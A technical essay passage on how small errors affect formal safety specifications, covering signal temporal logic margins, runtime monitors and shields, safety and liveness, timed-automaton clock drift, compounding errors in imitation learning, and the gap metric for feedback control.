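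Time margins measure how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes. One version measures how long each predicate has been true or false at each moment, counts that time as positive if true and negative if false, and then combines the values using the usual minima and maxima. For the braking rule, this gives a margin of 0.5 seconds if braking starts at 1.5 seconds and zero if it starts at 2 seconds. Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2023), in *Temporally Robust Multi-Agent STL Motion Planning in Continuous Time*, argue that spatial margins alone are not enough in time-critical systems, such as teams of cooperating robots.

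But time margins don't measure the size of a violation. A car that drives 1 cm outside its lane for a minute has a time margin of −60 seconds, although moving it 2 cm would bring it back inside. The table shows three ways of leaving a lane during a 10-second record.

| | 0.5 m out for 1 s | 0.5 m out for 10 s | 3 m out for 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space margin | −0.5 m | −0.5 m | −3 m |
| Time margin | −1 s | −10 s | −1 s |
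| Average distance outside the lane | 0.05 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |

The space margin does not distinguish the first two cases, and the time margin does not distinguish the first and third. The average distinguishes all three and ranks the second as the worst, but if there is a wall 2 metres beyond the lane, only the third car hits it.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues faced this problem in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), when planning routes for cars that cannot obey every rule at once. In one scenario, a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The space margin gives the same score to two manoeuvres that stray equally far, even though only one returns to the lane. In a simulated junction where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a planner that used only a time margin drove the car off the road and did not bring it back.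 This is predictable, because a time margin ignores how far the car strays. If the car will be outside its lane for the whole planning period anyway, going further out does not worsen the time margin.

Averaging works well for a single "always" rule, but Halder and colleagues object to it when a specification joins several rules. If one rule has a margin of −100 and another a margin of 0.1, one averaging measure gives about −50 for the pair, which understates how badly the car broke the first rule. Their measure adds the size and duration of a violation within each predicate and still takes the ordinary minimum across rules. In tests on 21 hand-made paths around the broken-down vehicle, it distinguished the manoeuvres well, as did several of the averaging measures.

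Adding the size of a violation to its duration requires a weight that converts time into units of size. In their driving tests, Halder and colleagues count each further 0.2 seconds of violation as one unit of size, which is a metre for the lane rule. They use the same weight for every predicate, whatever its unit.

The ordinary margin mixes units too. For both rules in the earlier trace, the combined margin is the smaller of 0.5 m and 1 m/s², so the gap rule determines it. If the gap is measured in centimetres instead, its margin is 50 and the braking rule determines the combined margin.

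Halder and colleagues avoid some of these comparisons by ranking the rules, so that avoiding a collision always comes before staying in lane. Under a strict ranking, however, a difference of 0.001 in a higher rule outweighs any difference in the rules below it, so they sort violations into levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much worse one. Someone has to set these levels for each rule, and can base them on how much harm a violation does, which the margin doesn't measure.

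### Yes-or-no predicates

Some predicates have no natural margin. For example, a gripper either holds an object or does not. One can assign +1 to "yes" and −1 to "no" and apply the usual rules, but the result gives no more information than a yes-or-no verdict. The Lipschitz theorem does not help either, because the predicate's value changes discontinuously.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing distance with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image, and similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. An engineer provides reference images of a condition, such as "object not grasped". The margin is a threshold minus the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding.

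In their example, the robot must never grasp the object, and the margins in four successive frames are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019. The margin of the "always" rule is the lowest of these, −0.019. By the fourth frame, the gripper has grasped the object. The violation is complete even though the margin is tiny, because the margin measures a difference between images, not a degree of grasping. The falling margins did give some warning, however, which a yes-or-no predicate could not have done.

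Kapoor and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. From each of n calibration recordings, they take the largest distance among the frames where the condition truly holds. The threshold is the kth smallest of these n distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 40 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 37. With probability at least 1 − α, the monitor then recognises every frame in a new recording where the condition holds. The proof assumes that the new recording is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Moving to a different kind of workplace can break that assumption.

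The protection this gives depends on the rule. If the rule forbids being near the obstacle, a monitor that recognises every frame in which the robot is near it will miss no violations. If the rule requires that the object not be grasped, recognising every frame in which it is not grasped only prevents false alarms. A generous threshold may even make the monitor miss a violation by accepting a frame in which the robot has grasped the object.

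On recordings of real robots performing five tasks, the monitor agreed with labels derived from the gripper's own sensors in 94 per cent of frames on average. It got the order of the phases right in four of the five tasks, and the phases of the fifth had overlapping embeddings. The margin protects only against small changes in the embedding, and a small change in the image may move the embedding a long way unless someone proves a bound such as the certified radius used for classifiers.

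### Tightening the rule

If a sensor's error is always below δ metres, a designer can require a measured gap of more than 2 + δ metres instead of 2. Whenever the measurements satisfy this tighter rule, the true gap satisfies the original one. Tightening a rule that has a condition means making the condition apply more often. If the car must brake whenever the gap is below 7 metres, the tightened rule must make it brake whenever the measured gap is below 7 + δ metres.

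The same allowance can cover changes between readings. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a margin computed from samples determines whether the continuous signal satisfies the rule. Suppose the gap changes by at most 4 metres per second. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a reading, so the gap is never more than 0.2 m below the nearest reading. If the sensor's error is also below 0.2 m, a measured margin of 0.5 m is enough. With a reading only every 0.5 seconds, the gap could be 1 m smaller between readings, so a 0.5 m margin would no longer guarantee that the rule holds. For rules with deadlines, enough readings must also fall within each time window.

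Tightening also lets engineers transfer a result from a model to the real system. If every trace of the system stays within δ of some trace of the model, and every trace of the model has a margin above δ, then the system complies. It is not enough for every trace of the model to be close to some trace of the system, because the system might have other traces that are far from every trace of the model. In *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, Fainekos and Pappas obtain such a δ for linear systems with uncertain parameters from an approximate bisimulation, which pairs the states of two systems so that each system can match the other's moves while their outputs stay close.

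Das and colleagues instead compute a disturbance that the system can certainly tolerate. For a system that returns to rest according to x′ = −x + d, where the disturbance d never exceeds ε, their bound on the deviation at time t is (1 − e^(−t))ε. This is always below ε, so a margin of 0.5 covers any disturbance up to 0.5 if L is 1. The calculation assumes that the equation describes the real system.

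Tightening a rule can make it impossible to follow. In a corridor 4.5 metres wide, a robot that must keep 2 metres from each wall has a strip half a metre wide to move in. Adding a sensor allowance of 0.3 metres on each side eliminates the strip. A controller that treats such rules as absolute then has no permitted action and usually stops, which can itself be unsafe. Wu and Lyu see this kind of deadlock in press reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

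### Enforcement and shields

A monitor that reports a violation may do so too late to prevent the harm. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes several ways to act earlier. An enforcement monitor changes a program's output by suppressing an action, inserting one or terminating the program. A system that must respond continuously, such as a car's controller, often cannot wait while a monitor holds back its actions. For such systems, a shield corrects the output without delaying or skipping a step. Fisman and Sudit propose a consultant, which only recommends the next action and adjusts its advice if the operator does something else.

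Suppose a shield checks a car's controller every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 4 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. When the gap is 4.2 m, the controller proposes to keep going. One step later the gap would be 3.8 m, and even full braking would then leave only 1.8 m, less than the 2 m the gap rule requires. The shield brakes fully instead, and the car stops 2.2 m from the obstacle. The margin of the gap rule is still 2.2 m when the shield steps in, because the shield acts on whether a safe continuation will exist after the next action, which depends on speed and brakes as well as on the gap.

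The shield is therefore only as good as its model of the car. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 2.67 m to stop and ends up 1.53 m from the obstacle. A designer can combine the two remedies by building the shield for the weaker brakes. The shield would then intervene while the gap was at least 4.67 m, and on a dry road it would often brake earlier than necessary.

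According to Fisman and Sudit, enforcement monitors and shields are essentially limited to safety properties, although some monitors can handle certain liveness properties if they have partial knowledge of the system. A shield can keep a stationary car 2 metres from a stationary obstacle forever by holding the brakes on, but the car will then never reach its destination. No single step violates the rule "eventually arrive", so there is never a last moment when the shield has to act.

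## Safety and liveness when errors become arbitrarily small

A car can still satisfy the rule "eventually arrive" no matter how long it has stood still. Every liveness property can likewise still be satisfied after any finite trace, so being close to one is worthless under the usual distance between infinite traces.

### The prefix distance

The usual distance between two traces depends only on where they first differ. Kupferman sets it at 2^(−n) for traces that first differ at step n, so two traces that agree for nine steps and differ at the tenth are at distance 1/1,024. Identical traces are at distance zero.

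In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave definitions that match this distance. If a trace violates a safety property, then after finitely many steps no continuation can satisfy the property, and any finite trace can be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property. They state that, under these definitions, safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

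A closed set contains every trace at distance zero from it. Safety properties are closed because any trace that violates one has a first step n after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Every trace that agrees with it through step n also violates the property, so the violating trace is at a positive distance of at least 2^(−n) from every allowed trace.

A liveness property is a dense set, so every trace is at distance zero from it. Given any trace, we can copy its first n steps and then continue in a way that satisfies the property. The new trace is less than 2^(−n) from the original, and we can make n as large as we like. A trace in which a lift never comes is therefore at distance zero from "every call is eventually answered", just like a trace in which the lift answers every call at once. The harm curve of a liveness property starts at its maximum, because h(0) already takes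 the worst trace into account.

Measuring the share of changed events does not help with this kind of rule either. Suppose a trace has a request at every other step and never a grant. If we change the events at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on into grants, every remaining request is eventually followed by a grant, but the share of changed events in the first n steps falls to zero as n grows.

### Rules that combine safety and liveness

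Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for example, requires that a program's result is right if it stops (safety) and that it does stop (liveness). The prefix distance measures only violations of the safety part. A program that runs forever is at distance zero from total correctness, because after any number of steps its record could still be extended to one that ends with the right result.

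Their second theorem is stranger. As long as there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Take the rule that a tank must stay at or below 100 bar, and split it in two:

- The tank keeps the limit, or it eventually settles at 50 bar forever.
- The tank keeps the limit, or it eventually settles at 60 bar forever.

No trace can settle at both pressures, so only traces that keep the limit meet both requirements. But each requirement on its own is a liveness property, so every trace is at distance zero from it, even one that reaches 200 bar at the first step. A trace that is close to each of several requirements is therefore not guaranteed to be close to all of them together.

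### Late violations and discounting

Suppose step n is the first after which a trace can no longer satisfy a safety property. Some allowed trace agrees with its first n − 1 steps, so the distance is exactly 2^(−n). A violating trace that is ε-close therefore breaks the rule no earlier than step log₂(1/ε). A tank that bursts at step 1,000 is at a distance of about 10^(−301), but the harm is the same as if it had burst at step 1. If the same harm is possible at every step, the rule is brittle under the prefix distance.

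The result changes if later harm counts for less. Suppose the harm at step t is at most C and has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that no harm occurs before the violation. The total harm of a trace that breaks the rule at step n is then at most

C(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + …) = Cγ^n / (1 − γ)

Since n is at least log₂(1/ε), the harm curve satisfies

h(ε) ≤ C/(1 − γ) × ε^(log₂(1/γ))

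This bound goes to zero as ε does, so the rule is no longer brittle. For γ = 1/2, the bound is 2Cε, which is proportional to distance. For γ above 1/2, the exponent is below 1, and the bound rises more steeply than any straight line near ε = 0. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99C for a violation at the first step and drops below C only if the violation comes at step 459 or later, when the distance is at most about 10^(−138).

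Discounting needs a justification, because an injury in the tenth year of operation is as bad as one in the first. One justification is that the system may not last. If it has a probability 1 − γ of shutting down permanently before each new step, then γ^n is the probability that it is still running at step n. Without a reason of this kind, the bound is small only because we chose to give later harms less weight.

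Discounting does not help with liveness properties either. Suppose each step a patient waits does some harm, with later steps weighted less. The rule "the patient eventually gets treatment" allows waits of any length, so some allowed traces do almost as much harm as never treating the patient.

For one class of rules, any trace that is close enough to the rule also satisfies it. Kupferman describes rules for which both violation and compliance can always be detected after finitely many steps. Each such rule has a bound k such that the first k steps determine whether a trace complies. For "the alarm sounds within the first ten steps", k is 10. Any trace at a distance below 2^(−k) from the rule agrees with an allowed trace for the first k steps, so it satisfies the rule.

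### Adding a deadline

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) explains that no monitor can refute "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and none can confirm it, because a later request may go unanswered. If the rule adds "within 5 time units", a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time runs out. Kupferman notes that a rule with such a fixed time frame can often be checked using a record of only the last k steps.

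A deadline also lets a system nearly comply. A grant after 6 time units is 1 unit late and a grant after 500 is 495 units late, though both satisfy the original rule. The prefix distance is still the same for both, because both traces break the new rule at the same moment. A time margin, like those for signal temporal logic, does measure the difference. If each extra unit of waiting adds at most L to the harm, a grant at most ε late does at most Lε more harm than one that arrives at the deadline.

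However, someone has to choose the deadline. A system that always answers after 6 units satisfies the original rule but fails the new one on every request, even if nobody minds the extra unit.

### Response times and approximate safety

One can give every infinite trace a score instead of setting a deadline. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety to such scores. A score is safe if every false claim that a trace's score is at least v can be refuted from some finite prefix of the trace. It is co-safe if the same holds for claims that the score is at most v.

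Their main examples are response times, in clock ticks. Suppose a system has so far answered three requests, after 3, 7 and 2 ticks.

| Score | Values still possible | False claims that finite records refute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal response time | 0, 1 or 2 | "at least v" |
| Maximal response time | 7 or more, including infinity | "at most v" |
| Average response time | anything from 0 to infinity | none |

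Maximal response time is useful for enforcing a promised limit, because a single wait over the limit shows that the promise was broken. By contrast, a billion prompt answers don't constrain the average response time over an infinite run. That average can be infinite although every request gets an answer, for example if the waits are 1, 2, 3 ticks and so on.

Henzinger and colleagues also allow a fixed error. Each finite record of a trace sets an upper limit on the trace's score. A score is α-safe if, on every trace, these limits converge to a value at most α above the true score. Suppose an operator starts with 100 points, loses 100/2^n points if a tank first exceeds its limit at step n, and loses 5 points if the log is never uploaded. No finite record can rule out a later upload, but the upload changes the score by only 5 points, so the score is 5-safe. Similarly, a score is β-co-safe if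 the lower limits converge to a value at most β below the true score, and in this example β is zero.

Their monitor theorem covers scores that are limits of values computed from finite records. If such a score is always a finite number and is both α-safe and β-co-safe, then for every δ above α + β there is a monitor with finitely many states whose reading is within δ of the correct value for every finite record and for the whole infinite trace. The proof shows that only finitely many finite records leave the possible values spread over δ or more. The monitor stores these records and stops changing its reading once the record so far is no longer one of them.

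In the tank example, let δ be 6. After six steps without a violation, the final score must lie between about 94.2 and 100, so the monitor can stop. If the tank bursts at step 7, the frozen reading is still accurate to within 6 points. The theorem guarantees that the reading is close to the score, and this score gives almost no weight to a late burst.

None of the three response times meets the theorem's conditions, because the future can change each result by an unlimited amount. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues show that the scores that are both safe and co-safe, with no error allowed, are exactly the discounting ones (*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, 2023). For any tolerance, a discounting score has a fixed number of steps after which the rest of the trace cannot change the score by more than that tolerance.

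### An automaton that is safe only with perfect clocks

A specification can also be brittle because of small errors in the system's timing. A timed automaton is a model with a finite number of locations and several clocks. Each transition between locations has a guard, which is a condition on the clocks, and may reset some clocks to zero. The standard analysis assumes that all clocks run at exactly the same rate. Puri showed that its results can be wrong if the clocks drift by even a tiny amount. *Robust safety of timed automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) then extended the analysis to guards that are slightly too wide, so that a transition can happen a little early or late.

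De Wulf and colleagues give an example with two clocks, x and y. The automaton starts in location 1 with x = 1 and y = 0, and it has three transitions:

- It can move from location 1 to location 2 while x is at most 2, which resets x to zero.
- It can move from location 2 back to location 1 once y is at least 2, which resets y to zero.
- It can move from location 2 to the error location if x is 0 and y is at least 2.

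With perfect clocks, the automaton can leave location 1 only within the first time unit, since x starts at 1. When it arrives in location 2, y is at most 1, which is too low for the error transition. It must wait at least one more unit for y to reach 2, and x grows by the same amount. It returns to location 1 with y = 0 and x at least 1, so y is again at most 1 at the next arrival in location 2. The same holds in every later cycle, so the automaton can never reach the error location.

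Now suppose every guard is too wide by Δ = 0.1. The automaton can leave location 1 as late as x = 2.1 and location 2 as early as y = 1.9. The table shows a run that does both in every cycle.

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x on entering location 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| y on entering location 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the fifth cycle, x is 0 and y is 1.9, which is enough to satisfy the widened error guard. In general, x falls by 2Δ per cycle, and the error location becomes reachable after about 1/(2Δ) cycles. If the clocks count seconds and Δ is a millionth of a second, that takes 500,000 cycles of about 2 seconds each, or about 12 days, so a week of testing would not reveal the error.

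If Δ is the measure of distance, the worst-case harm jumps from zero with perfect clocks to total at every positive Δ. The failure requires timing errors in the same direction cycle after cycle, whereas random errors would partly cancel. One longer wait in location 2 would also undo the accumulated error, but the automaton's rules do not require one.

Changing the error transition to require y to be at least 3 instead of 2 removes the problem. Since x cannot fall below zero, the automaton cannot spend more than 2 + Δ in location 1. The widened error guard also lets x rise to Δ in location 2, so y is at most 2 + 2Δ when x satisfies the guard. The guard requires y to be at least 3 − Δ, so the error location is unreachable for every Δ below 1/3. De Wulf and colleagues give the same tolerance.

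### Proving safety for some positive drift

The general remedy is to prove that the system stays safe for some positive timing error. Trying every possible error is infeasible, and treating the error as an unknown in the analysis does not work in general. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) notes that this problem is undecidable for automata with three clocks and a single unknown, so no algorithm can solve every case. Puri instead computed the set of states reachable under every positive drift, however small.

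De Wulf and colleagues proved that if this set contains no bad state, then for some positive drift and some positive widening of the guards, the automaton never reaches a bad state. The proof rules out a system in which every positive error leads to some bad state, but no single bad state is reachable under all of them. It uses the fact that if two sets of clock values are defined by whole-number limits on n clocks and their differences, and the sets do not overlap, then they are at least 1/n apart.

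They also proved that drifting clocks and widened guards lead to the same set, so one calculation covers both kinds of error. The algorithm requires every cycle of the automaton to reset each clock at least once. They say it is too slow for practical use.

The result carries over to real hardware. Suppose a controller takes at most Δ_L to read its clock, evaluate the guards and act, and that its clock updates at least once every Δ_P. If the clock does not drift, then a proof of safety for guards widened by Δ covers the controller as long as

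Δ > 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P

With a loop time of 20 milliseconds and a clock update every 10 milliseconds, the right-hand side is 0.1 seconds. This is well within the redesigned automaton's tolerance of 1/3 if its clocks count seconds. De Wulf and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reject a controller that a detailed model of its hardware would show to be safe.

The theorem shows that a tolerance exists but doesn't give its size, and a tolerance of a billionth of a second would be useless to most engineers. *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking* (2021) therefore looks for the "robustness degree", the largest single amount by which all clock constraints can be loosened while the bad location stays unreachable.

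Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen showed that if a system runs for a finite time and its guards include their end points, the standard analysis gives the right answer for sufficiently small drift. For example, the original automaton is safe for 1,000 cycles if Δ is below 1/2,001. They showed the same for systems that run indefinitely if their clocks are regularly resynchronised, which stops the drift from accumulating.

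Gao, Avigad and Clarke developed a related idea, δ-decidability, for systems with continuous motion. Whether such a system can reach a bad state can be written as a formula about real numbers, often with functions such as sine, and no algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly. They loosen each condition in the formula by a chosen δ, so that "x is at least 100" becomes "x is at least 100 − δ". The algorithm then returns either that the original formula has no solution or that the loosened one does. The algorithm always finishes if all variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable. When the original formula has no solution but the loosened one does, either answer is correct.

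If the algorithm reports that the original formula has no solution, the exact system cannot reach the bad state within the time the formula covers. If it reports that the loosened formula has a solution, the ideal system may still be safe, but an error of size δ could make it reach the bad state. An engineer who wants proof that the system tolerates errors has to write those errors into the formula first. For the automaton with the error guard at 2, a formula that assumes perfect clocks has no solution, and the algorithm may correctly report this. Widening the guards gives the formula a solution, provided that it covers enough cycles for the errors to add up.

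## Small errors over many steps and in feedback loops

A tiny clock drift can add up over many cycles until a system fails, and small errors in probability can add up too. Suppose engineers have proved that a reference controller is safe, and a learned controller behaves almost like it but occasionally picks a different action. Each controller produces a probability distribution over traces. The total variation distance between these distributions, P and Q, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event A:

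TV(P, Q) = sup { |P(A) − Q(A)| : A is an event }

One such event is "the pressure exceeds the limit". If its probability is q under the reference controller, and the total variation distance between whole runs is ε, its probability under the learned controller is at most q + ε. The same bound holds for violations of any other rule, including rules that nobody has written down yet. However harm is defined, if the harm of a run is always between 0 and C, the expected harm rises by at most Cε.

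### From one step to many

Engineers are more likely to know the error per step than the distance between whole runs. Suppose that after any history, the two controllers' distributions over the next action are within ε of each other. We can then run both controllers side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they face the same situation, and the chance that they part at the next step is at most ε. The chance that they part at any point in T steps is then at most

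1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

Tε also bounds the total variation distance between the whole runs. If ε is one in a million, Tε is 0.001 for a thousand steps. For a million steps it is 1, which is useless as a bound because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

The risk of at least one failure grows with the length of the run. If a system fails with probability one in a million at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a million steps. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the failure rate per step must be no more than about one in 100 million.

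This result depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that one device in a million has a defect that makes it fail at every step, while the others never fail. The average failure rate per step is still one in a million, but the chance that a randomly chosen device ever fails stays at one in a million however long it runs.

Total variation distance is also too coarse for very rare events. Suppose the probability of an accident must be below one in a billion per run. If the reference controller meets this requirement and the learned one is within 0.001 of it in total variation distance, we know only that the learned controller's accident probability is below about 0.001, which is a million times the limit. A bound on the ratio of probabilities would be more useful. If no event became more than twice as likely, the accident probability would stay below two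 in a billion. The limit is hard to verify by testing instead, because 95 per cent confidence requires about three billion runs without an accident.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. For example, a neural network may learn to steer from recordings of a human driver, which mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If the network makes a mistake and the car drifts towards the edge, it faces situations that the recordings hardly cover, so it is likely to make more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound, and that the resulting bound on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

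*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in runs the expert controls. When the learner controls a run of T steps, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the learner follows the expert's path until its first mistake, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the learner's error rate at step t in the expert's runs. These rates add up to Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the total cost, since each remaining step costs at most 1.

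Errors can really grow this fast. Suppose a program must output the same bit at every step. It copies the previous bit, but flips it by mistake with probability ε. If someone always supplies the correct previous bit and ε is 0.001, the program makes one mistake per 1,000 steps on average. If it has to read its own previous output, every bit after a flip is wrong until the next flip. The expected number of mistakes then matches a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite:

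T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000 steps, so a run ten times as long has 60 times as many mistakes. In very long runs, about half of all bits are wrong.

The bound is much smaller if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road u is small, because a good driver soon steers back to the middle. Beside a cliff it can be as large as T. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. They start with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then hand the decisions over to the learner one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and these chances sum to Tε. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001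 and u = 5, the bound is 5, whereas T²ε is 1,000.

In this bound, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, which cannot be measured from recordings of the expert. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the training data. This requires an expert who is available throughout training.

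### What later work revised

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone is often not fundamentally worse than learning with the expert's help. Many researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade because of the T² bound. The paper studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models are trained with the same loss.

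Their proof looks at whole runs. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, it goes as follows:

1. The learner's loss of reward is at most R times the probability that it disagrees with the expert at any point in a run, where R is the range of the total reward.
2. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The recordings therefore do contain the relevant information.
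3. The probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which adds up (√p − √q)² over all possible runs.
4. Training with the logarithmic loss on n recorded runs makes that distance small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss of reward is at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n, where N is the number of policies that the learner can choose from.

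The number of steps does not appear in this bound. With 12 million possible policies, δ = 0.05 and 16,000 recordings, the learner loses at most about 1 per cent of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε, because an average error rate per step does not determine how the mistakes are spread across runs. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. Under their bound, as with the defective devices, a long run is no more dangerous than a short one unless more reward can be lost in it.

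How the loss of reward grows with T still depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range | no growth | T |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | T | T² |

When the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed to learn a useful policy can still grow in proportion to T² if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to a fixed range. Longer runs did not increase the loss, and in the Atari game they slightly reduced it.

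The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped this assumption, which may fail when a small model imitates a large one. Suppose the best available model is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the expert. Training with the logarithmic loss can then produce a model whose squared distance is of order ε²T, until it reaches a constant. Other objectives that sum a loss over the steps also lose a factor of order T in the worst case. A different method avoids this growth but is computationally impractical. They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid much of the growth for a simple class of language models.

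### Continuous actions

For continuous actions such as steering angles, total variation distance is usually too strict. If the expert steers at exactly 3 degrees and the learner at 3.001, the distance between their actions is 1, the maximum. The learner can at best keep its numerical errors small, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle down if left alone.

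Their proof uses a pair of systems, each with its own expert. With one choice of their parameter, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and changes at each step as follows, where u and v are the control inputs:

- In system 1, the next x is 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and the next y is −0.75x + v.
- In system 2, the next x is −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and the next y is v.

In all demonstrations x is zero, and both experts respond to y by setting u to −0.75y. The learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, or how its expert would respond to x. Suppose the learner copies this response to y and adds some response ax of its own. The y terms cancel, and each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. No value of a meets both conditions. Even with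 the best compromise, the error grows by about 19 per cent per step, or by a factor of 29 million in 100 steps. Both systems return to zero without control, so setting both controls to zero would be safe in either, but it would not imitate the expert.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert on a system of this type, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the errors in actual runs grew. Random control inputs did better than any of the learned policies.

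The theorem covers smooth policies whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in the experiments, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent it. The construction is a worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and saw no such growth.

### Two plants that look alike

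Feedback can turn a small difference between two systems into the difference between stable and unstable. Control engineers call the system under control a plant and describe it by a transfer function, a formula in a variable s that determines the output for each input. The plant is stable if every value of s that makes the denominator zero has a negative real part. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page of software documentation, compares two stable plants from a textbook:

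P₁ = 100/(s + 1)

P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P₂ has two extra delays of 0.025 seconds each, such as a slow motor or sensor might add. When the input switches from 0 to 1, both outputs climb smoothly to 100 over several seconds, and the curves are hard to tell apart. The plants' responses differ by at most 4.84 at any frequency, compared with a maximum response of 100.

Now add unit feedback, so that the plant's input is the target minus its current output. The stability of the whole loop depends on the solutions of 1 + P = 0. For P₁ the only solution is s = −101, so the loop is stable. For P₂, multiplying out gives

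s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0

We can use the Routh criterion to check whether such an equation has solutions with positive real parts without solving it. For s³ + as² + bs + c = 0, all solutions have negative real parts exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. Here ab is 136,080 and c is 161,600, so the loop is unstable and its output swings more and more widely.

At about 41 radians per second, or 6.5 cycles per second, the extra delays in P₂ bring its total delay to half a cycle, so the feedback adds to an error instead of correcting it. P₂ also amplifies the signal by a factor of 1.19 at this frequency, so the error grows each time it goes around the loop. P₁ never delays a signal by more than a quarter of a cycle.

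If we replace the delay of 0.025 seconds with an unknown delay τ, the same criterion shows that the loop is stable for every τ below about 0.0208 seconds. Harm stays constant up to this limit and then jumps. If the plant's gain is 1,000 instead of 100, the jump comes at about 0.002 seconds. Comparing only the plants' responses without feedback reveals neither limit.

Feedback can also make very different plants behave alike. The plant P₃ = 100/(s − 1) is unstable, so its output without feedback grows without limit, while that of P₁ levels off. Under unit feedback, however, the loops for P₃ and P₁ become 100/(s + 99) and 100/(s + 101), which behave almost identically.

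### The gap metric

The gap metric measures how similar two plants are for feedback purposes. *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation* (Young, 1998) defines it using a plant's graph, the set of all input-output pairs in which both signals have finite energy. The gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest distance from a pair of size 1 in either graph to the nearest pair in the other.

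This explains why P₁ and P₃ are close. To produce an output y that changes at rate y′, P₁ needs the input (y′ + y)/100 and P₃ needs (y′ − y)/100. These inputs differ by only 0.02y, so the two graphs nearly coincide. JuliaControl computes a variant called the ν-gap, which Vinnicombe introduced because it is easier to calculate. The ν-gap is 0.02 between P₁ and P₃, and 0.888 between P₁ and P₂.

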